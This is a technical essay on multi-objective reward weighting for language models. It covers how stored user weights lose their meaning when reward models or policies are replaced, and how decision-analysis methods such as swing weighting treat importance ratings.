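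Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much of such disagreement is a harmless shift. They trained ten scoring layers on the same data, with scores on a scale of 1 to 20. On chat prompts, the preferred response's score had an average variance of 4.22 across the layers, and its lead over the rejected response had a variance of 2.37. On reasoning prompts, the variance was 4.71 for the score but only 0.09 for the lead, so the layers agreed almost completely once shifts canceled. All ten layers used the same frozen language model, so separately trained models would probably disagree more.

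New training data can change both a reward model's scale and its judgments. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tuned one base model on several preference datasets and found that the resulting reward models' scores for the same responses had quite different means and variances. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose reward models were repeatedly retrained on new batches of preferences. The existing models correctly predicted only about 55–60% of choices in later batches of static chats and 50–55% in interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch.

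Skywork, for example, released a second version of its 27-billion-parameter reward model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that for the second version's dataset, Skywork removed the roughly 6% of comparisons (4,957) that overlapped with the RewardBench benchmark. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the cleaned data improved benchmark scores in most categories. The two versions ranked fifth and third on the leaderboard, so a developer could easily have treated the new one as a drop-in replacement. But its scores for one-word answers were less spread out, so keeping the old weight would have cut the reward's effective weight on those answers by a factor of 3.4.

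A reward model's values can change when developers build it from a different base language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. They asked for the greatest thing ever and compared how the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "family". The Llama-based model ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based one did, and relationship words lower. With 77,000 training pairs, this gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then a gap remained between each model and a third built on Qwen.

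Differences between unrelated reward models are even larger. In 2025, Christian and colleagues had their ten public models rank thousands of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) was 0.55, which means that two models put about 22% of pairs in opposite orders.

Retraining therefore tends to change the scale and the judgments together. A conversion factor can correct the scale, but some disagreement will remain.

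### Estimating the conversion factor

To estimate a factor, the developer scores a sample of responses with both models and subtracts each prompt's average. Suppose the old harmlessness scores then have a standard deviation of 1, the new ones have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.7. Three reasonable calculations give three different factors:

| Method | New units per old unit | Weight on new harmlessness | Both weights, rescaled to sum to 1 |
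|---|---|---|---|
| Regression of new scores on old | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.68, 0.32 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 2 | 0.20 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Regression of old scores on new, inverted | 2.86 | 0.14 | 0.81, 0.19 |

A regression slope is the correlation times the ratio of standard deviations. Responses that score one unit above average on the old model score 1.4 units above average on the new one, rather than 2, because some of what raised the old scores has no effect on the new ones. Responses that score one unit above average on the new model score 0.35 units above average on the old one, and inverting that slope gives 2.86. With a perfect correlation, all three methods would give 2.

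The right weight depends on whether the developer wants to preserve the total scores or the influence of harmlessness on the ranking. If helpfulness is uncorrelated with both the old and new harmlessness scores, a weight of 0.14 keeps the new totals as close as possible to the old ones on average. But this method gives a lower weight when the old and new harmlessness scores are less correlated, and a weight of zero when they are uncorrelated. Using the ratio of standard deviations to set the weight gives harmlessness as much influence on the ranking as before, even though the new scores partly measure something else.

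The ratio also restores the original weight if the developer goes back to the old model. Converting 0.4 to 0.2 and back returns 0.4. If each conversion instead uses the regression that best predicts one model's scores from the other's, 0.4 becomes 0.14 and then 0.196, so a round trip roughly halves the user's weight. Kane (2021), in *Symmetric Least Squares Estimates of Functional Relationships*, shows that the slope of the reversible line is the geometric mean of the two regression slopes when both are expressed in the same direction. In this example, that is √(1.4 × 2.86) = 2.

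Neither regression nor matching standard deviations makes poorly correlated scores interchangeable. In *Quantifying Error and Uncertainty Reductions in Scaling Functions*, Moses (2014) compares the errors that remain when one test score is used in place of another. At a correlation of 0.7, regression reduces uncertainty about the replaced score by 29%, and matching standard deviations reduces it by 23%. Below 0.5, matching standard deviations is worse than giving everyone the average score. Moses cites a recommendation to link two scales only if their correlation is at least 0.87, the level at which regression halves the uncertainty.

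A factor can also be right on average and wrong for particular prompts. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that when two tests aren't equatable, the conversion between them may differ across groups of examinees. A developer can check for the same problem by estimating the factor separately for different kinds of prompts, such as medical, coding and casual ones. If the factor is 1 on medical prompts and 3 on casual ones, using a single factor of 2 gives harmlessness 0.5 times its old effective weight on medical prompts and 1.5 times on casual ones.

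### When only the policy changes

Replacing the policy can change what stored weights mean, even if the developer keeps every reward model. Suppose the system converts rewards to standard scores, and a user gives helpfulness and a second quality weights of 0.5 each. Under the old policy, the rewards for both qualities had a standard deviation of 1. The new policy gives more consistently helpful answers, so the standard deviation for helpfulness falls to 0.5. If the developer recomputes the statistics on the new policy's responses, the effective weights on the raw rewards become 0.5/0.5 for helpfulness and 0.5/1 for the other quality, or about 0.67 and 0.33 when rescaled to sum to 1.

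One unit of helpfulness is now worth two units of harmlessness instead of one. A response with one more unit of helpfulness and 1.5 fewer units of harmlessness than another used to score lower overall and now scores higher, although neither the user nor the reward models have changed. The same change happens gradually within a training run that keeps renormalizing, but here it happens all at once, at a release.

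Recomputing the mean as well hides progress, because the average standard score is then zero for both policies, even if the new one is much more helpful. Kolen describes the equivalent mistake in testing, where an exam board rescales each session's scores to the same average. Students who sit the exam with a weaker group get higher scores for the same performance, and nobody can tell whether results are improving from year to year.

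### Ways to keep stored weights usable

When the policy is updated, the simplest remedy is to keep normalizing with the means and standard deviations from the original reference sample. Each weight then keeps its meaning in raw reward units. These statistics don't help when the reward model changes, because they are in the old model's units.

A developer who does recompute the statistics should store the original ones with the weights. In the example above, multiplying each weight by its reward's new standard deviation and dividing by the old one restores the original trade-off on the new scale. The resulting weights are 0.25 and 0.5, or 0.33 and 0.67 when scaled to sum to 1. The record should also name the reward model version and the KL coefficient.

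When replacing a reward model, the developer can hold responses fixed as anchors, instead of the statistics. Subtracting one anchor's score from the scores of other responses to the same prompt sets the zero point, and a second anchor sets the unit. Suppose an unsafe answer and a safe answer to the same question scored −1 and 3 on the old model and score 1 and 9 on the new one. The gap has grown from 4 to 8, so one point on the old scale corresponds to two on the new one. If the system always sets the unsafe answer to 0 and the safe one to 1, the weight applies to the gap between them and doesn't need to change when the reward model is rescaled.

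A unit defined by the score gap between only two responses is unreliable. In the chat data of Banerjee and colleagues, the gap between two responses had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across the ten scoring layers. If the true gap between two anchors were 5 points, a single pair could easily be off by 30%. Averaging the gaps of 100 pairs would reduce this error to about 3% if the errors were independent. Recomputing standard scores on a fixed set of responses works similarly, and amounts to using the ratio of standard deviations as the conversion factor.

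The anchors should be similar in topic and source to the responses that the system will score. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models tend to score text from their own base model higher than other reward models do, so anchors from a single language model could shift the zero when the reward model's base model changes. Anchors may also become outdated, such as medical advice that was safe when the developer chose it.

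Kolen warns that errors accumulate when each new version of a test is linked only to the previous one. If every conversion had an independent random error of 10%, nine updates in a row would produce an error of about 30%. A developer who stores the original model's scores for the anchors can avoid this by linking each new version directly to the first.

If the weights came from a user's choices, the developer can save those choices, with the full text of the prompts and responses, and refit the weights using the new model's scores, without a conversion factor. Shenfeld and colleagues already recompute a user's weights from all the collected answers each time the user gives a new one, so the same calculation could run after an update. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) starts each user from weights learned across many users, which would help when a user has made few choices.

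Even a few saved choices can help. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with many outputs and gave more weight to the outputs that best matched a user's choices. With five or fewer choices per target, this improved accuracy by 20% across 32 personalization tasks. Selecting among ready-made outputs is easier than estimating an exchange rate, so five choices may not be enough to recover a weight like 0.6.

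| Remedy | New policy, same reward models | Rescaled reward model | Reward model that judges different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the normalizer | Keeps the trade-off | Doesn't correct the scale | Doesn't correct the scale |
| Storing the normalizer with the weights | Allows exact conversion | Also needs a conversion factor | Also needs a factor, which is only approximate |
| Anchoring to fixed responses | Keeps the trade-off | Keeps the trade-off | Matches the unit but not the judgments |
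| Refitting to saved choices | Unnecessary with fixed units | Works, with some estimation error | Finds the weights that best fit the choices |

Refitting has drawbacks too. The saved choices are between the old policy's responses, which may not involve the same trade-offs as the new policy's, and storing conversations raises privacy concerns. A user who set the weights with a slider has no saved choices to fit, but the developer can have the old system choose one response from each of a set of pairs and fit new weights to those choices.

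### Counting reversed choices

Before releasing an update, a developer can test it on a fixed set of response pairs by finding each pair's winner under the old models and weights, then under the new ones, and counting how many winners change. Many of the pairs should trade one quality against another.

The count of reversed choices can show how much of the problem is scale. Suppose differences in helpfulness and old harmlessness are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the new harmlessness score is exactly twice the old one, leaving the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 reverses 11% of choices, and halving the harmlessness weight reverses none. If the new score still has twice the standard deviation but its correlation with the old one is only 0.7, leaving the weights alone reverses 20%. Adjusting the harmlessness weight by the ratio of standard deviations lowers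 this to 14%, and the best possible weight lowers it to 13%. The remaining 13% comes from the new model's different judgments, so no weight can remove it. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of such an estimate is about one percentage point.

Some reversals are improvements, since developers usually replace a reward model to correct its mistakes. Pairs the user has already chosen between help separate good reversals from bad ones. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) uses a similar measure for classifiers, a compatibility score based on new mistakes that the previous version didn't make. The paper describes earlier work in which training an update to avoid such mistakes generally lowered its overall accuracy. A developer who insists on zero reversals may therefore lose some of the new reward model's benefit.

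The test doesn't detect a change in overall strength, such as a doubling of both weights, but comparing the standard deviations of the old and new totals within each prompt would.

No published study appears to have measured how well users' weights carry over from one reward model version to another. The nearest evidence comes from *The Missing Coefficients*, which inferred weights over 29 rewards for two simulated users and then trained a new policy with each set. Excluding ties, the first user's judge preferred that user's policy to one trained with equal weights in 98% of comparisons, and the second user's judge in 85%. Each judge also preferred its own user's policy to the other user's at least 98% of the time. The inferred weights were therefore useful for training a new policy, but the 29 reward models stayed the same throughout.

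## Can weights be read as importance ratings?

Papers on language models often describe a reward's weight as its importance. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, such as jobs or cars, have debated this interpretation since at least the 1970s. Their standard answer is that an importance rating can serve as a weight only if it refers to a stated range of outcomes.

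### Weights as scaling constants

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe the model that most decision analysts use, the additive value function:

v(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + …

Here x₁ is an option's level on the first attribute. The function v₁ converts that level to a value between 0, for the worst level under consideration, and 1, for the best. The weights λ sum to 1, so an option with the best level of every attribute has a total of 1. Moving the first attribute from worst to best always adds λ₁ to the total. λ₁ is therefore a scaling constant, and it has no meaning until someone specifies the worst and best levels.

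If every unit of an attribute has the same value, the weight follows from its price per unit p and its range R, the distance between its worst and best levels:

λᵢ = pᵢRᵢ / (p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …)

Suppose a user values one unit of helpfulness as much as one unit of harmlessness, and the candidate responses span 2 units on each reward. If each reward is normalized by its range, the correct weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If new candidates widen the helpfulness range to 4, the correct weights become 4/6 and 2/6, or 0.67 and 0.33, although the user's preferences haven't changed. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) states that, other things being equal, a greater range requires a greater weight.

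Leaving both weights at 0.5 would lead to wrong choices. Suppose response A leads response B by 3 units of helpfulness and trails it by 2 units of harmlessness. This user prefers A. But on the new scales, the helpfulness lead adds 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375, while the harmlessness deficit subtracts 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.5, so the system picks B.

"Cost matters most" is incomplete for the same reason. It could be true when flats differ in price by £200,000 but false when they differ by £500. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, give the example of space in London flats. If all the flats on offer are cramped, space should have a small weight, even for a buyer who cares about it a great deal. Likewise, harmlessness should have a small range-based weight when every candidate response is safe.

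Without a stated range, two people can also give the same rating and mean different things. Two users may both rate harmlessness twice as important as helpfulness, one thinking of bomb-making instructions and the other of mild swearing. Hayashi (1999), in *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies*, lists this ambiguity among the main criticisms of the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that asks people how much more important one criterion is than another.

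### Asking about swings

Swing weighting includes each attribute's range in the question. Respondents picture an option with every attribute at its worst level and say which attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. They then rate the other swings relative to it, and the analyst divides each swing's points by the total.

Suppose the candidate responses run from 60 to 80 on a helpfulness scale of 0 to 100, and from −1 to 3 on a Bradley-Terry harmlessness reward. A user gives the helpfulness swing 100 points and the harmlessness swing 50, so the swing weights are 0.67 and 0.33. Before applying them to raw rewards, the developer has to divide each weight by its range. This gives 0.033 per unit of helpfulness and 0.083 per unit of harmlessness, or 0.29 and 0.71 when rescaled to sum to 1. Both pairs of weights describe the same preferences,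 although helpfulness has the larger weight in the first pair and the smaller in the second. Few users could judge a swing from −1 to 3 without examples, so the developer would have to show them responses at both ends of the range.

In trade-off weighting, people identify changes they value equally instead of rating importance. A job seeker might say that raising a salary from $25,000 to $27,000 is as good as raising vacation from 10 days to 20, the full vacation range. If the full salary range is $10,000 and every dollar has the same value, the vacation range is worth a fifth of the salary range.

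In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) argue that swing weights follow directly from the additive model, whereas importance weights have no mathematical definition. They quote Ward Edwards's rejection of SMART, a rating method he had published in the 1970s. In 1994, he and Hutton Barron called it "not intellectually acceptable" because its weights ignored ranges. Parnell and Trainor also observe that their students say they understand swing weights and then go back to rating importance.

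### Fischer's experiments

Fischer ran two experiments to test whether people adjust their weights when the range changes. Baron (2000) writes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that respondents considered jobs with starting salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and vacations of either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. The second vacation range is twice as wide, so if each day has the same value, the weight of vacation relative to salary should double.

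Suppose someone gives salary a weight of 0.8 and vacation a weight of 0.2 when salary varies by $10,000 and vacation runs from 10 to 20 days. Each vacation day is then worth 0.02, the same as $250 of salary. If the vacation range becomes twice as wide, the weights must change to about 0.67 and 0.33 to preserve that trade-off. A respondent who repeats 0.8 and 0.2 halves the implied value of a vacation day to $125.

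Fischer compared three ways of asking people for their weights. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports the results on an index that is 0 if people don't adjust their weights at all and 1 if they adjust them fully.

| Method | What respondents judged | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | The weight of each attribute | 0.12 |
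| Swing weights | The ratio between the value of one full range and another | 0.62 |
| Trade-off weights | The change in one attribute that matches the full range of another | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Respondents who rated importance directly hardly adjusted for the range, even though the question stated it. The other two methods led to statistically significant adjustments, but smaller ones than the additive model requires. Trade-off questions also gave the most important attribute more weight than either of the other methods did.

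Baron describes a further improvement from a 1996 study he ran with Greene, in which respondents named both intervals, such as an amount of tax and a percentage cut in land bought for national parks that would matter equally. Their answers were more sensitive to quantity than when the question fixed one interval. A developer could similarly show a user pairs of example responses and ask them to find a loss of helpfulness and a gain in harmlessness that cancel out.

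### Value trade-offs without importance

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) starts from the exchange rate, which Keeney calls a value trade-off, instead of the weight. It identifies 12 mistakes that people often make when they set these trade-offs. In a 1992 book that Baron cites, Keeney called weights that don't respond enough to range "the most common critical mistake".

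Baron shows how large this mistake can be with a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, in which people were willing to pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that prevented 4. If the smaller reduction is worth $100, the larger one is worth $120, so the price per injury prevented falls from $25 to $10. We can't safely apply either figure to a third device. Asking only whether safety is more important than money would never reveal this problem.

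Keeney, Hammond and Raiffa developed a method called even swaps that avoids importance ratings. The course slides *Making Decisions* apply it to a choice between two offices. The Lombard office has 700 square feet and costs $1,700 a month. The Montana office has 950 square feet and costs $1,800 a month after an earlier adjustment for its better office services. The decision maker judges that 250 extra square feet at Lombard would be worth $250 a month, so a hypothetical Lombard office with 950 square feet at $1,950 is as good as the real one. Montana is the same size as this hypothetical office, costs less, has better access to customers and has the same commute, so it is the better choice. The decision maker never has to rate the importance of office size. The slides advise people to think about the amount they are swapping rather than the apparent importance of the objective.

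### Three readings of importance

Even when the weights and the range of each reward are known, "more important" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a reward changes the total more per unit, that it changes the total more across its full range, or that it accounts for a larger share of the variation in totals.

Suppose a developer scores responses for safety and tone. One unit of safety is worth 1 and one unit of tone is worth 3. About one response in a hundred is dangerous and scores 0 for safety, while the rest score 10. Half of the responses score 0 for tone and half score 2. The safety scores have a range of 10 and the tone scores have a range of 2, but both have a standard deviation of about 1.

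| Reading | Safety | Tone | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 1 | 3 | Tone |
| Value of the full range | 1 × 10 = 10 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Safety |
| Share of the variance in totals, if the rewards are uncorrelated | 1² / (1² + 3²) = 10% | 3² / (1² + 3²) = 90% | Tone |

All three rows describe the same weighted sum. Safety differs in only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs of responses, but it decides all of them, because a gap of 10 outweighs any difference in tone. Tone decides about 49% of pairs, and the rest are ties. So a user can correctly say that safety matters more, because the stakes are larger, even though an engineer correctly finds that tone drives most choices.

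In a weighted sum of raw rewards, each weight should be the reward's value per unit. In a decision analyst's additive model, each weight is the value of the reward's full range. Full-range values also work as weights after min-max scaling if the sample's minimum and maximum match the intended range. The share of variation fits the aim of equalizing each reward's influence in training.

Mixing up the readings causes errors of a predictable size. The full-range values of 10 and 6 rescale to weights of 0.625 and 0.375. If the developer applied those weights to the raw rewards, one unit of safety would be worth 1.67 units of tone instead of a third of a unit. That is five times the correct value, because the two ranges differ by a factor of five.

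When rewards are correlated, there is also no unique way to calculate each one's share of the variation. For example, if two other rewards have the same weights and standard deviations as the previous pair but a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their weighted total is 1 + 9 + 3 = 13. The 3 comes from the correlation, so it belongs to both rewards jointly and can be divided between them in different ways.

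Some people who say that safety comes first may mean a fourth thing, strict priority. They would compare responses on safety and use tone only to break ties. Morton and Fasolo note that people often use such rules to avoid difficult trade-offs. The weighted sum happens to follow this rule in the example, but it would not if safety scores could also differ by 1, because a tone advantage of 6 would outweigh that difference.

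### Do people have a fixed range in mind?

Importance ratings would be usable without a stated range if people always had the same range in mind. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) found that ratings hardly changed with the available options, and proposed that people do have a constant range in mind. They suggested that people judge importance against their own set of plausible outcomes, and see no reason to revise that set when an option is removed.

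Monat found some support for the idea that people look beyond the options in front of them. He asked 42 people to rate the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, and 88% said they had compared the two with other restaurants they knew. He suggests that someone who says "saving lives is ten times as important as saving money" similarly has a range in mind, perhaps 1 to 1,000 lives and $10,000 to $100,000, and would protest if someone applied the claim to trillions of dollars.

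The idea did poorly in a direct test. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for ranges that the researchers stated. Monat objects that the participants never named the endpoints they had in mind, so the test didn't pair the ratings with the right scales. The objection is fair, but it also means that a rating is of little use until someone has asked for the endpoints.

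Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to range. Morton and Fasolo describe a splitting bias, in which people give a criterion more total weight when the list divides it into parts. A settings page with separate sliders for toxicity, dangerous advice and privacy would probably lead users to put more total weight on harmlessness than a page with a single slider, and the extra weight would come from the page's layout.

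A developer wouldn't need stable ratings if people at least had stable prices per unit, because multiplying the price by the range would give the weight. If an hour is worth $20 to someone, it should be worth $20 whether the options differ by one hour or by ten, but the weight on the full range should be ten times as large when they differ by ten.

The trade-offs people actually make are only partly stable. Baron and Beattie mostly found that the range of the options didn't affect these trade-offs when people rated whole options, but Mellers and Cooke later found such effects in choices between apartments. Baron then asked 53 people how much more they would pay for the same product at a nearer store. To save an hour of travel, they would pay about $16 more for a $90 CD player, but about $29 more for a $270 television. People therefore seem to have judged the extra money as a proportion of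 the purchase price.

The set of options can also affect how much people are willing to pay. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, estimated from an experiment that the average participant would pay about 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added to the choice set. Such effects are a problem for systems that infer weights from pairwise choices. If users compare extreme responses but later receive ordinary ones, the inferred exchange rate may differ from the one they would apply to the ordinary responses.

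### Monat's fixed scales

Monat concludes that analysts should switch from local to global scales instead of trying to correct people's ratings. He calls a scale local if it runs from the worst option on offer to the best. A global scale runs from a level the decision maker would call terrible to one they would call excellent, whether or not any current option reaches either. With global scales, people rate importance in the ordinary way, and their ratings stay the same when the options change.

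His main example is a choice between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. On local scales, the cheapest car, the Cavalier, gets 10 points for price and the most expensive, the Accord, gets 0. The Cavalier wins easily, although the Accord costs only $200 more and is better in every other way. Fully adjusting the weights for range would lower the weight on price to 0.18 and make the Accord win. With an adjustment of 0.62 on the sensitivity index, the level Fischer found for swing weights, the Cavalier would still win narrowly, by 5.07 to 4.94.

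On a global scale from $20,000 to $12,000, the three prices score between 4.9 and 5.1. The Cavalier's price advantage is worth only about 0.18 points (0.7 × 0.25). The Accord's lead in performance, 8 against 5 on a fixed 10-point scale, is worth 0.3 by itself, so the Accord wins with the original weights.

Monat tested the proposal on similar choices between cars, televisions and guitars. Each participant used both methods, global scales with importance ratings and local scales with swing weights. Both methods gave nearly everyone the expected top choice. Lower in the ranking, however, swing weights led 14% of participants to put the Cavalier above the mid-priced Saturn and 23% to put a Hitachi television above a Sony, while global scales never produced either ordering. In the guitar experiment, where few people gave price a high swing weight, the methods performed about equally well.

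Ranking the Cavalier above the Saturn isn't clearly a mistake, since a buyer might prefer $100 to one extra mile per gallon and one point of style. The television result is harder to defend, because the Hitachi was only $9 cheaper and slightly worse in reliability and sound. Among participants whose two rankings of the televisions disagreed, the median weight on price was 0.32 for both a global range of about $1,600 and a local range of $19. These participants probably answered the swing question as if it were about importance in general.

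The experiments changed the scale and the question together, so they can't show that importance ratings are correct on a global scale. Monat questions using swing weights on a global scale because he thinks this would correct for range twice. In the additive model, however, the correct weight on any scale is the value of moving between its endpoints, which on a global scale is the swing weight for the global range. An importance rating is correct only if it happens to equal that weight, and Monat leaves the comparison between the two to future work.

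Carlos Bana e Costa anchors his scales at levels that people would call neutral and good, rather than at extremes. According to Morton and Fasolo, he and others claim that swing weights on such scales closely match direct importance ratings. Morton and Fasolo knew of no direct test of this claim. They consider questions about importance meaningless without ranges and refuse to answer them.

### Who chooses the endpoints?

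With a global scale, the difficult judgment is choosing the endpoints rather than the weight. In Monat's car experiment, the prices participants considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the prices they considered excellent ranged from $10,000 to $22,000. Suppose two buyers both give price a weight of 0.4, but one buyer's endpoints are $10,000 apart and the other's are $50,000 apart. On a total that runs from 0 to 1, saving $1,000 adds 0.04 for the first buyer and 0.008 for the second, a fivefold difference despite the equal weights.

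Endpoints also depend on whether people draw on experience or imagination. In Monat's example, a shopper relying on experience might say eggs range from $0.80 to $3.50 a dozen, while one imagining the cheapest and most expensive eggs in the world might say $0.10 to $10. The second range is 3.7 times as wide, so with the same weight, each cent counts 3.7 times less. In his television and guitar experiments, 53% of the reasons people gave for their endpoints referred to experience and 41% to imagination. People who knew less about a product relied more on imagination.

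The scale of a harmlessness reward could be very wide if its worst endpoint is imagined. If that endpoint is a working recipe for a biological weapon, the difference between a careful and a slightly careless answer about painkillers may cover 1% of the range, and would then have almost no effect even with a high weight on harmlessness. If the worst endpoint is a rude reply, the same difference might cover half the range, and dangerous answers would score far below zero.

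Endpoints also change over time. In 1973, one of Monat's colleagues considered 15 cents an excellent price for a gallon of gasoline and 40 cents a terrible one. By 2009, his endpoints were $1.25 and $4.00. The range had grown elevenfold, so an unchanged weight would mean that each cent mattered an eleventh as much. Monat considers this flexibility an advantage, because people's sense of a good price should keep up with the market. But if a system stores the weight without the endpoints, the trade-off can change with no change in the stored number.

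### When does a weight keep its meaning?

A weight on a fixed scale has a stable interpretation only if the user's preferences are additive. Smith and Dyer recommend checking two conditions. Mutual preferential independence holds if the trade-offs between some attributes stay the same when the others change. Difference independence holds if an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others.

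Helpfulness and harmlessness may fail both. Making instructions more helpful improves a response about baking bread but worsens one about making a nerve agent. With a fixed positive weight, the extra helpfulness adds to the score in both cases, so the harmlessness reward has to be sensitive enough to cancel that increase in the second.

Smith and Dyer give an example of preferences that pass the first check and fail the second. A person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. Asked for the quality level halfway between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally say 0.6. But starting from 50 years of life, they would give up 40 years to raise quality from 0.2 to 0.447, and the same 40 years to raise it from 0.447 to 1. The halfway point in an additive model is therefore 0.447, and an analyst who used 0.6 could rank lives in the wrong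 order.

The same thing can happen with responses. Suppose a user values an answer at its accuracy times its relevance, each scored from 0 to 1. An answer with 0.5 on both is worth 0.25, while answers with (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) are each worth 0.18. If the weights sum to 1, a weighted sum ranks the balanced answer above the first alternative only when the weight on accuracy is below 0.43, and above the second only when it is above 0.57. No weight does both, so no importance rating this user could give for accuracy would produce the right ranking. Adding the logarithms of the two scores would, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, but the weights would then apply to proportional changes in the scores instead of unit changes.

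If preferences are additive, the anchors also have to stay fixed, as they do when a developer stores reference responses with the weights. A developer who moves an anchor has to adjust that attribute's weight. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness has 0.4 over a range of 4 units. Adding a more dangerous response as the new worst anchor widens the harmlessness range to 6 units. The harmlessness weight then has to rise to 0.4 × 6/4 = 0.6, and both weights become 0.5 after rescaling to sum to 1. The user still gives up the same amount of helpfulness for each unit of harmlessness.

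Finally, the reward has to keep measuring the same quality. If a new harmlessness model also penalizes rudeness, fixed anchors can preserve the unit, but the same weight now also applies to a penalty the user never agreed to.
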